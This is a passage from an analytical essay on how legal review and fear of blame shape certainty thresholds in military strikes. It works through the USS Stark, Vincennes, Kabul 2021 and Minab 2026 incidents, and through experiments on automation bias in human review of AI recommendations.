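The fullest research on military lawyers is Craig Jones's book *The War Lawyers* (2020), which draws on interviews with lawyers who advised on American and Israeli operations. Jones argues that lawyers have become part of the process that produces strikes. They rule some strikes out, but they also show commanders how to carry out others lawfully, and their approval gives those strikes an authority they would otherwise lack.

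There seems to be no published count of how often a lawyer's advice changes a strike, and such a count would be hard to interpret. Planners at two headquarters might each consider 100 targets. At the first, they drop 20 because they know the lawyer would object, then submit the other 80, of which she rejects two. At the second, they submit all 100, and the lawyer again rejects two. The rejection rates are similar, at 2.5 and 2 per cent, but legal review stopped 22 strikes at the first headquarters and two at the second. A low rejection rate could mean that planners already follow the law when choosing targets or that the lawyer approves targets with little scrutiny.

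Clearance can also affect the decision to fire that follows it. Suppose a supervisor expects more blame for a wrongful strike than for a missed attack, so her threshold under the earlier formula is 0.69. If she thinks the lawyer who cleared the strike would share the blame for a wrongful one, the blame she expects for it might fall from 50 to 20, which lowers her threshold to about 0.62. If holding fire on a cleared target would also look timid, the blame she expects for a missed attack might rise from 10 to 40, which lowers her threshold to 0.50, and she would be willing to fire on a truck that is as likely as not to be harmless.

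She might also mistake legal clearance for evidence. A lawyer who approves a strike on the truck is telling her that she may fire if the software has identified it correctly, and the approval gives her no new information about whether it has. Suppose she treats the approval as a second opinion and thinks hostile trucks receive it twice as often as harmless ones. In her estimate, the odds that the truck is hostile would rise from 87:13 to 174:13, or from 87 to about 93 per cent. That would take her past even the 90 per cent threshold of someone who dreads prosecution.

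Legal clearance could prompt more care if it came with a condition. For example, "lawful if the liaison officer confirms that no delivery is due" shows the supervisor which evidence matters, and she would find it awkward to explain later why she did not obtain it. A general statement that hostile trucks are lawful targets permits the strike without specifying what she should check first.

Soldiers can also have legal permission to fire well before they are certain that a target is hostile. Military Times reports an example from a September 2026 congressional hearing on AI in the military. Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. A lawyer could plausibly have approved a shot, but Ellison made eye contact with one of the men, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's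 wedding. A single case that ended well cannot show how often taking a longer look is worth the risk, and a supervisor watching through a drone's camera would not have seen the man's face.

### Courageous restraint in Afghanistan

Critics of military lawyers and restrictive rules argue that soldiers who fear an investigation hesitate, and that this gets them or their comrades killed. The best-documented test of this claim is the tactical directive General Stanley McChrystal issued in July 2009, soon after he took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan.

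The directive told leaders to scrutinise and limit air strikes on homes and other places where civilians were likely to die. McChrystal accepted that this put his troops at risk, but thought alienating Afghans was riskier. The policy became known as courageous restraint. A British general proposed a medal for it, but the idea never won wide support.

Much of this does not depend on review. McChrystal was telling soldiers that a civilian death hurt the campaign more than they had assumed, which is a reason to raise the threshold for firing even if nobody investigates. Felter and Shapiro cite evidence of that harm. In Iraq, a typical incident in which the American-led coalition harmed civilians led to about two extra insurgent attacks in the average district over the next two weeks, and to about 1.6 fewer tips from residents of the province over the next week. In Afghanistan, ISAF analysts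 found that attacks on the coalition stayed higher for fourteen weeks after its forces killed civilians. Holding fire to spare civilians might therefore have protected other soldiers too.

In the year after the directive, the number of casualties attributed to American, NATO and Afghan government forces fell by 28 per cent, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. ISAF killed or wounded about 40 civilians per thousand combat incidents before the directive and about 20 afterwards. Insurgents killed or wounded about 150 per thousand incidents throughout.

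Felter and Shapiro conclude that troops adopted the policy, but in their data the rate began to fall in late May 2009, more than a month before McChrystal issued the directive, which makes the directive's role less clear. They attribute the early decline to the new emphasis from the top. This is plausible, since the previous commander had lost his job in early May, but they have no comparison group, and the detailed series covers only thirteen months. Felter had also led the ISAF team that explained McChrystal's intentions to the troops and produced the fourteen-week finding, so he was not a neutral observer.

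The soldiers' accounts in the same essay support some of the critics' case. A Ranger company commander described a platoon from another company that came under fire from a thick-walled compound. One Ranger was seriously wounded, and the platoon could not stop the shooting with its own weapons. The platoon asked for a missile from a helicopter, but commanders refused and ordered it to withdraw. The company commander said such missions were the hardest to explain to his men. A senior British sergeant complained that his soldiers were not allowed to shoot back at insurgents who fired on them.

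According to Felter and Shapiro, none of the directives took away the right to self-defence, so the sergeant was describing something stricter than the written rule. Extra caution can build up as an order passes down a chain of command. Suppose a general wants 80 per cent certainty before a strike on a house, and each of three commanders below him adds five points to avoid criticism. A soldier then needs 95 per cent. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in July 2010, seems to have seen this problem. He kept the emphasis on civilian lives but made protecting troops an equal moral duty, and he forbade subordinate commanders to add their own restrictions.

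Another Ranger commander said his men understood the directive's importance, but a major reason they complied was fear that they would get the unit into trouble with senior leaders and its task force would be shut down. He also thought that however well they behaved, an inquiry by the Afghan president would usually support the worst version of events.

Rangers who carried out a raid in Ghazni province in 2010 said their bullets had passed through an enemy fighter and hit a woman they could not see. The unit's inquiry supported their account. An Afghan presidential inquiry concluded that nobody had threatened the Rangers and that no Taliban had been there.

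These men feared their superiors' displeasure and a hostile inquiry, and the accounts do not mention prosecution. Such scrutiny also fails one of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for useful accountability, that people must believe the reviewer wants an accurate answer. A soldier who expects condemnation whatever his method gains nothing from a better one. He can lower his risk of blame only by shooting less often, so this kind of scrutiny should raise his threshold for shooting without making him better at telling a fighter from a farmer.

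It is unclear whether restraint led to more soldiers' deaths. Felter and Shapiro don't estimate how many died because someone withheld fire, and a few refused missiles are not enough to estimate it from. They concede that the restrictions protected the Taliban as well as civilians, and think this probably contributed to a large rise in total civilian deaths that year, most of which insurgents caused. But the harm insurgents did in each combat incident stayed about the same during 2009, so any such effect must have come from more fights.

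Restraint may also have had benefits that soldiers under fire could not see. In January 2010 a crowd in Helmand province, angry at a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran, threw rocks and bricks at a unit of Marines, several of whom suffered concussion. Their rules allowed them to use force, but none did. In the following months the battalion was among the most successful at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told it where they were. The Marines' discipline may explain both their restraint and the tips, since a well-led unit is likely to be good at holding back and at getting information from local people.

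These accounts contain very little evidence about premature commitment. The platoon that wanted a missile knew that the people in the compound were hostile, and its superiors were weighing the risk to anyone else inside. ISAF's figures do not show whether soldiers looked longer, asked more questions or changed their minds. The directive probably raised the threshold for using heavy weapons, and some soldiers may have hesitated while they learned the new rules. One infantry officer recalled that the first directives were the hardest to accept and that his unit eventually adjusted.

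### American law and command since 2025

Since 2025 the United States has been moving away from restraint. That February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to replace the most senior uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, saying he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders. He also eased limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. In September 2025 he told generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

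Legal advice did not stop the boat strikes that began the same month, in which American forces attacked vessels that the government said were carrying drugs. In November 2025 NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at the command responsible had thought the strikes unlawful and that more senior officials had overruled him. The Washington Post reported that a Justice Department opinion had concluded that the personnel involved would not face prosecution.

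An opinion of that kind removes most of the personal risk of a wrongful strike, but not the risk an officer takes by refusing to take part. If fear of prosecution mainly makes people hesitate, the opinion should make them readier to act again. If the fear also makes them check more carefully before striking, they will do less of that checking. Nobody has published evidence on how the opinion affected the crews, and their dispute was about whether the strikes were legal at all, not about errors such as mistaking a water truck for a bomb.

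In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to approve anti-drone systems faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and lawyers should finish their reviews of such weapons within ten days. The memo does not change the rules for operating the systems. But its requirement to explain rejections resembles the emissions experiment, in which people rejected fewer of the AI's figures when rejecting one meant extra work. A similar rule for strikes would probably make supervisors slower to override a judgment that a target is hostile.

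The main American policy on human control is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build weapons that let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to any use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgement depends on the weapon and the setting. Operators need not control a weapon constantly, but they and whoever authorises its use must follow the law of war.

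Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further intervention. The supervisor's weapon would probably count as semi-autonomous because it waits for her to press a key to confirm, whether or not she has looked at anything else. At the September hearing, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control. A person may lack the time, information or authority to challenge the machine's recommendation.

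The directive's wording may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but no revised directive appears to be public, and Military Times still described the 2023 version as current in its report on the hearing. The memorandum's accountability section makes commanders answerable for preventing censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but does not mention mistaken strikes.

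According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official told reporters that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command. A supervisor who expects part of the blame for a wrongful strike to fall on the software is therefore contradicting her own department, and as the earlier arithmetic showed, that expectation would make her too ready to fire.

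American forces have also revised their targeting doctrine, the official guidance on how they choose what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes a version approved in April 2026, weeks after the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab and during cuts to civilian-protection staff. The new doctrine contains added material on reducing civilian harm and a warning against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It also discusses future systems in which AI would initiate an action and a person would monitor it, whereas a person now initiates the action.

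If software starts an attack within seconds, nobody can ask a lawyer about a particular truck. Her advice has to come earlier, when commanders decide which kinds of target the software may engage and how much civilian harm they will accept. She would be consulted before anyone had formed a view of the truck, which is the timing that worked best in the laboratory. But no evidence about the truck would exist yet, so she could only help set the rules for judging it.

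Conditions can also change between her advice and the attack. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, or whether the commander would be responsible if the drones attacked something else. Article 57 would still require someone to call off the attack once it became apparent that the targets were not military, and only whoever was monitoring the swarm might be able to notice.

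## What do three investigated incidents show?

American investigators have examined the conduct of two warships in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, a drone strike in Kabul in 2021 and a missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab in 2026. Investigators can establish what people did and sometimes what they overlooked, but they have a much harder time establishing that fear of review influenced anyone, because radar recordings and logs contain little evidence of such fear.

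### Two warships in the Gulf

On 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors and wounding 21. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ship was in international waters, well outside the war zones the two countries had declared. An American radar aircraft had warned the crew of the approaching jet at eight in the evening, about an hour before the missiles struck.

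The crew of the USS Stark decided too early that the Iraqi jet was harmless. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and its aircraft regularly flew down the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, so another flight caused little alarm. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the U.S. Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987), did not accept that excuse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*, he concluded that the ship could have defended itself without taking the first hit if its combat system had been used properly. His team accused the captain, Glenn Brindel, of "laxness".

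The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* cited officials as saying that Sharp had recommended a court-martial. The Navy instead reprimanded Brindel and his weapons officer and let them resign. Brindel was already due to hand over command for unrelated reasons, so losing it was a smaller punishment than it looked. But the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that he had been one of the Navy's promising young captains, and officers who later took ships into the Gulf almost certainly knew what had happened to him.

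On 3 July 1988, Captain Will Rogers of the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both airliners and Iranian fighters used. His crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter, and he shot it down. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died. Rogers decided to fire a little under four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

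Kahn and colleagues say the crew rejected a correct identification, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) supports only part of that claim. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team found that Aegis, the ship's radar and combat system, had worked as designed. Its recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members told Rogers that the aircraft was descending and linked it to a military code. Fogarty's team thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

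However, Aegis supplied heights, speeds and codes without identifying the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had to work that out themselves. The large screens in the control room did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so somebody had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. The crew seem to have misread the measurements without knowing it, which makes the Vincennes a poor example of people distrusting an algorithm.

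Newspapers pointed to human error before the Pentagon published the findings. The Press' *No Navy comment on Vincennes report* (1988) reported that investigators blamed a series of human mistakes rather than a major fault in Aegis. The Los Angeles Times' *Human Error Reportedly Cited in Downing of Iranian Airbus* reported that they attributed the mistakes to the stress of a first battle.

Fogarty's explanation is close to a definition of premature commitment. After a report of a military signal, a sailor relaying information about the aircraft became convinced that it was an F-14. He then seems to have unintentionally distorted later readings to fit an attack. Fogarty's team called this "scenario fulfillment".

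### From the Stark to the Vincennes

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the Stark report in September 1987 and the Vincennes report in August 1988. In the second endorsement, he considered Rogers's decision in light of the attack on the Stark. After that attack, Navy captains had received revised rules making clear that they did not have to wait to be shot at and that they had a duty to protect their crews.

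The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe telling reporters that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. Crowe's account suggests that Rogers was waiting for proof that the aircraft was harmless and would fire if none came.

The threshold formula shows how a colleague's punishment could produce such a rule. Suppose a captain gives equal weight, 50 each, to shooting down a harmless aircraft and failing to stop an attack. He fires when the probability of an attack exceeds 50 per cent. If Brindel's case adds 50 to the weight of failing to stop an attack, the captain's threshold falls to 50/150, or about 33 per cent, and he will fire on an aircraft even when it is nearly twice as likely to be harmless as hostile.

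It is unclear whether this happened to Rogers. The attack that killed 37 sailors would have alarmed any captain in the Gulf even if the Navy had reprimanded nobody. The reprimands and the revised rules also both followed that attack, much as New York introduced its shooting rule and its review board together. Nobody can now separate the effect of a captain's fear of blame from the effects of his fear of a missile or his obedience to new orders.

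A second American warship, USS Sides, was nearby that day and operated under the same rules. Its captain, who also knew about Brindel, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. He was not fighting gunboats at the time, so the comparison is rough, but it counts against the idea that the memory of the Stark was enough by itself to make a captain fire.

A lower threshold also can't explain why sailors reported a climbing aircraft as descending. If the Stark contributed to that mistake, it probably did so by making an attack the first explanation that came to mind, since people under pressure tend to stick with their first idea. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that anyone on the Vincennes was thinking of the earlier inquiry.

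The lesson for later captains is clearer. On the day of the shootdown, President Ronald Reagan called it a "proper defensive action" and promised a full investigation (Reagan Library, 1988). In August the Pentagon cleared Rogers and his crew. Investigators faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain, and the Defense Department withdrew an administrative censure. A captain who compared the two cases would have noticed that holding fire had ended Brindel's career, while killing 290 civilians had not ended Rogers's. Rogers was in combat when he decided and Brindel was not, which may justify the difference, but a captain weighing the consequences of each mistake might not allow for that.

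### A white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and more than a hundred Afghans at a gate of Kabul airport during the American evacuation. Three days later an American drone fired on a car that intelligence had linked to a second attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him, two other men and seven children, the youngest aged two and three, according to the Center for Civilians in Conflict.

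The table outlines the surveillance. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who investigated the strike, kept his full report classified.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 August | The bombing at the airport gate |
| Morning of 29 August | A strike cell in Qatar wrongly identifies Ahmadi as a threat and starts to follow his white Toyota Corolla |
| The next eight hours or so | Ahmadi drives around Kabul, carries colleagues and loads containers of water |
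| Two minutes before launch | A child is visible on the drone's video, but nobody watching notices |
| Shortly before 5 p.m. | The drone fires as the car stands in the courtyard of Ahmadi's home |
| Afterwards | Central Command says that secondary explosions show the car carried explosives |
| 17 September | The Pentagon admits that the strike was a mistake |
| 3 November | Said presents his findings |

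The strike cell had strong reasons to fear missing an attack. Thirteen comrades had just died, and The Post Millennial reported that the forces involved believed they had to strike the car before it got closer to the airport. They were also right that an attack was coming. Overt Defense's *No Disciplinary Measures Recommended Over Mistaken Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) notes that Islamic State did target the airport with rockets from a vehicle, though it wasn't Ahmadi's. As in the Gulf, both the danger and the prospect of blame for failing to stop it favoured firing, so we can't tell from this case how much the blame mattered.

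The cell had about eight hours, some three hundred times as long as the supervisor has with her truck. The extra time did not help, and it may have done harm, because a longer watch gives suspicious viewers more ordinary events to misread. Suppose the watchers start with a 20 per cent belief that the driver is a bomber, or odds of 1 to 4. They see him make five stops, and their suspicion leads them to judge each stop twice as likely if he is a bomber as if he is not. The odds double five times and reach 8 to 1, a probability of 89 per cent. If the stops were really just as likely for an aid worker on his rounds, the probability should still be 20 per cent.

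Said blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Confirmation bias is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already thinks. Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that he thought the flaw lay in how the intelligence was interpreted, and that he recommended procedures to make misinterpretation less likely in self-defence strikes.

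CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reports that reviewers saw the child in the footage, but this evidence calls for some caution. The reviewers already knew that children had died, and they could replay the recording until they found one. The operators were watching live and believed they were looking at a bomber. It is unclear how many viewers without that belief, or with only one chance to look, would have seen the child.

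Said found no violation of law and no criminal negligence, and described an "honest mistake". He left discipline to the commanders, and in December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would punish nobody. This precedent could reassure careful operators that reviewers will not punish them for an unlucky result, which is how process accountability ought to work, but it could also teach careless operators that an honest belief is enough to avoid punishment.

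Central Command's early claim about secondary explosions looks like defensive bolstering by a whole headquarters. After taking a public position, its officers treated the blast as proof of it until witnesses and journalists disputed their account. The public record does not include what members of the strike cell said to one another during the eight hours before the launch, so the case cannot show whether any of them were bolstering then.

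### A school in Minab

After Kabul, the Pentagon built up teams to locate civilians and question targets before a strike. By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of those teams. That morning at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab during lessons.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, ordered an inquiry, but nobody outside government has seen its report. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials directly involved in the inquiry, who described a strike with American Tomahawk missiles and a cascade of preventable failures. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Cooper told members of Congress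 in May that the attack coincided with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base.

Death counts vary. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead in March. In April the prosecutor in Minab announced 156 deaths, 120 of them pupils, and United Nations investigators used his figure, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) gives the same total, made up of 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a clinic worker. Bloomberg counts at least 123 children killed, and the monitoring group Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

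The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as part of the compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and entrances separated it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them in a system that was not linked to the main database.

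NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown walls that were standing in 2017 and a pitch that was there in 2018. Either the image was older than reported, or it was too coarse, or someone mistook the walled-off school for part of a naval base. The last possibility would be a failure to revise, and a newer image might not have prevented it.

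Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* quotes a former senior defence official on how such entries survive. Specialist analysts designate targets years in advance, with layers of oversight, but a site may then go unreviewed until someone proposes to strike it. The commitment to "hostile" was therefore made years before anyone now under scrutiny saw the file.

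### What Maven did

Officials told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, staff used the Maven Smart System to do much of the work on target lists in minutes. Maven draws on more than 150 kinds of data. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes a Pentagon official as saying it replaces eight or nine separate systems with a single display. Somebody entered the Minab site with other possible targets, still labelled as a Guard facility, and it was recommended as a target for the first day. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day.

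Nothing published shows that software decided to attack a school. The New Indian Express points out that analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, and that confidence in the military label stayed high throughout. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported, citing sources, that people were at fault. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

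Even if that is right, the software may have changed what people thought they needed to check. Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why. Someone with that expectation would take the absence of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound, a form of automation bias that leads to omission errors. Suppose that one record in ten is out of date. If the software flags 80 per cent of stale records and no sound ones, an unflagged record has only about a 2 per cent chance of being stale (0.02 out of 0.92). If the software never looks for stale records, the chance is still 10 per cent, but a user who expects it to flag them would believe the chance is about 2 per cent.

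CNN's Cohen, however, reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that critical databases did contain warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of his sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), drawing on the same reporting, adds that the alerts were embedded in the platform staff use to develop targets.

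Both accounts rest on unnamed officials. They could both be true if the people who expected a warning from Maven were not the people who overrode warnings elsewhere. But the accounts have different implications for review. A planner who relied on Maven for a warning failed to look, and might have looked if he had expected to explain his decision. A commander who saw a warning and went ahead already had the evidence and accepted the risk, so the prospect of an inquiry could have affected his decision only if it made that risk seem worse than a delay.

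The layers of human review did little because they were not independent. Suppose that five people examine a target and each has an even chance of noticing that it is a school. If each looks at different evidence, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. But if all five read the same record, and it lists the target as a naval base, the fifth reader is no more likely to find the error than the first.

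### Fewer people to ask

Before 2025, a civilian-harm team would routinely have reviewed a site like Minab, although no rule required it. Hegseth's cuts reduced such teams across the Pentagon by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten people to one, according to Bloomberg's sources. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. Officials attribute this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to keep the team out of the planning, so a bigger team might not have reviewed it either.

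The workload alone would have made real checking difficult, because planners had only days to assess more than 1,000 targets. One person working twelve hours a day for three days could have spent about two minutes on each target, roughly as long as the supervisor has with her truck. Ten people working the same hours could have spent about 21 minutes on each, which might be enough to find a recent satellite image and see a football pitch. Even so, the officials were not sure that a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about the school.

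Military commanders had wanted to keep the programme. Defense One (2026) reports that in early 2025 Hegseth asked them whether to cut 65 per cent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or abolish the effort. None chose abolition, and nine preferred the first option, the smallest cut. The Intercept (2026) found that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk to seven civilians and two service members.

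The inspector general of the Department of War (DoW, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) found in *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the programme, which Congress had required by law. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that this may violate federal law and increases the risk to military missions. The evaluation began in late 2024, long before the strike, and assessed the programme as a whole. It therefore supports Bloomberg's account of the staff cuts but provides no evidence that they caused the deaths in Minab.

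A former chief of harm assessments at the centre told The Intercept that the evaluation was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security notes that the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general, and that his successor's earlier ties to the administration raised concerns about the office's independence. If the office did favour the administration, its criticism of the cuts is more credible.

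### Whom did the planners fear?

The people who chose targets for the first day of the war had more reason to fear being slow than being wrong. The administration had demanded an overwhelming assault. For *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) spoke to more than a dozen current and former national-security staff, who said the administration had let lower-ranking people authorise lethal force, widened the categories of target and fired inspectors general. In terms of the threshold formula, a planner would have expected little blame for a wrongful strike and a good deal for leaving a place on the target list unfilled.

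The certainty threshold may have had little to do with the strike, so weaker accountability was not necessarily the cause. If planners were 99 per cent sure that the site was a naval base, they would have approved the strike even with a threshold of 95 per cent. Stricter review could have saved the school only by making someone look for more evidence, or by making commanders heed the warnings that CNN's sources describe. Nobody has published testimony from the planners about what they expected to happen if they were wrong.

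Those who might investigate had clearer reasons for fear. After an important strike, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) almost always review all the intelligence. Cohen reports that by early July nobody had ordered such a review for Minab. A year earlier, the same kind of analysis had contradicted President Donald Trump's claim that strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and Hegseth later fired the agency's director. One of Cohen's sources said that senior leaders did not want a repeat. An American official instead told him that the independent inquiry replaced the agency's review and that the two could not run at once.

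If the sources are right, the reviewers answered to a known and powerful audience. Planners who watched the director lose his job could reasonably have doubted that their own work would get an honest review. Central Command also shared what investigators had learned in interviews with only a handful of officers, Cohen reports, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not use it to avoid the same mistake.

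Outside pressure has grown, but the report has still not been released. In July about two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that there was no justification for withholding an unclassified account. In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Its investigators said that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

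The non-binding UN finding differs sharply from Said's verdict on Kabul, although investigators in both cases found that people had believed a false label. Part of the difference may come from the evidence, since the signs of a school in Minab had been visible for years, while the Kabul cell was following a moving car. Part may come from who was judging, since a Pentagon general examined Kabul and outsiders examined Minab. A planner would draw different conclusions from the two cases about how much checking is enough.

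Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay the report until after the November midterms but had not made a final decision on timing (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Both houses of Congress were drafting provisions to force its release. By 27 November the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions, according to ABC Color, and an Iranian court had begun hearing compensation claims from the victims' families.

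### Incidents chosen because they went wrong

The time between first impression and launch was under four minutes on the Vincennes, about eight hours in Kabul and several years in Minab. In all three, people kept an early judgement that a target was hostile although evidence against it was available. This suggests that premature commitment can happen without a shortage of time. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to check a source that does not already reflect the first impression, such as a liaison officer's list.

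Even this conclusion comes from cases that investigators chose because people died. Suppose that one strike in a hundred is wrongful, and that inquiries find confirmation bias in 80 per cent of wrongful strikes. If the bias appeared in only 6 per cent of sound strikes, learning that a team showed it would raise the chance that its strike was wrongful from 1 to about 12 per cent. If it appeared in 60 per cent of sound strikes, the chance would rise only to about 1.3 per cent. Without inquiries into sound strikes, nobody knows whether the true rate is nearer 6 or 60 per cent.

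Studying only one type of failure can be misleading, as the Stark and the Vincennes show. Someone who studied only the Stark would conclude that captains should fire sooner on approaching aircraft that do not answer. That rule might have saved the 37 sailors who died, but it is also roughly what Rogers did a year later, when the Vincennes shot down an airliner. To judge the rule, one would need to know how many aircraft flew towards American ships in the Gulf, how many were hostile, and how often crews could tell which ones were.

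The number of investigations does not show how many mistakes Central Command made. In May 2026 Cooper told senators that there was one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. That is about 0.007 per cent, but Central Command may have made far more mistakes than it investigated. The same month he said that the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, and the inspector general noted that the military had stopped paying for a database that could have helped. Hindustan Times reports that the UN mission examined a second American strike from 28 February, which killed 22 people in the town of Lamerd, and considered it a war crime too.

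Looking only at investigated incidents also hides any benefit from the prospect of review. If a supervisor remembers that her decision will be logged, calls the liaison officer and lets a water truck through, nobody opens an inquiry, and her decision is missing from the cases used to study accountability.

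## How could review be arranged so that it catches a wrong confirmation?

The inquiries into Kabul and Minab began after people had died. To stop a wrong confirmation earlier, an armed force has to change either what the supervisor does before she presses the key or what she expects reviewers to look at afterwards. Several ways of doing this have some experimental support, though no experiment involved real weapons.

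### Deciding before the machine's call appears

The most direct way to keep the software's 87 per cent from influencing the supervisor is to hide it until she has watched the video and recorded her own estimate. Designers call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and a duty to name an alternative serve the same purpose.

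Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people online. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a pictured meal and replace it. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right three times in four. Some people saw each suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others saw it only after giving their own answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

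When the AI was wrong, people with a forced pause chose the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent for people who saw the suggestion at once. People with no AI were right 49 per cent of the time, so the pause recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Over all the questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well, at 57 and 56 per cent. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, those averages imply that people with a forced pause did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67 per cent against 72. For operators at a console, that would mean fewer wrongful strikes and a few more missed attacks.

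The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so this experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. Participants found the systems with pauses more complex, but they were not significantly less trusting of them or less willing to use them. Participants also tended to do worse with the systems they liked more, so surveying supervisors' preferences is a poor way to choose a design.

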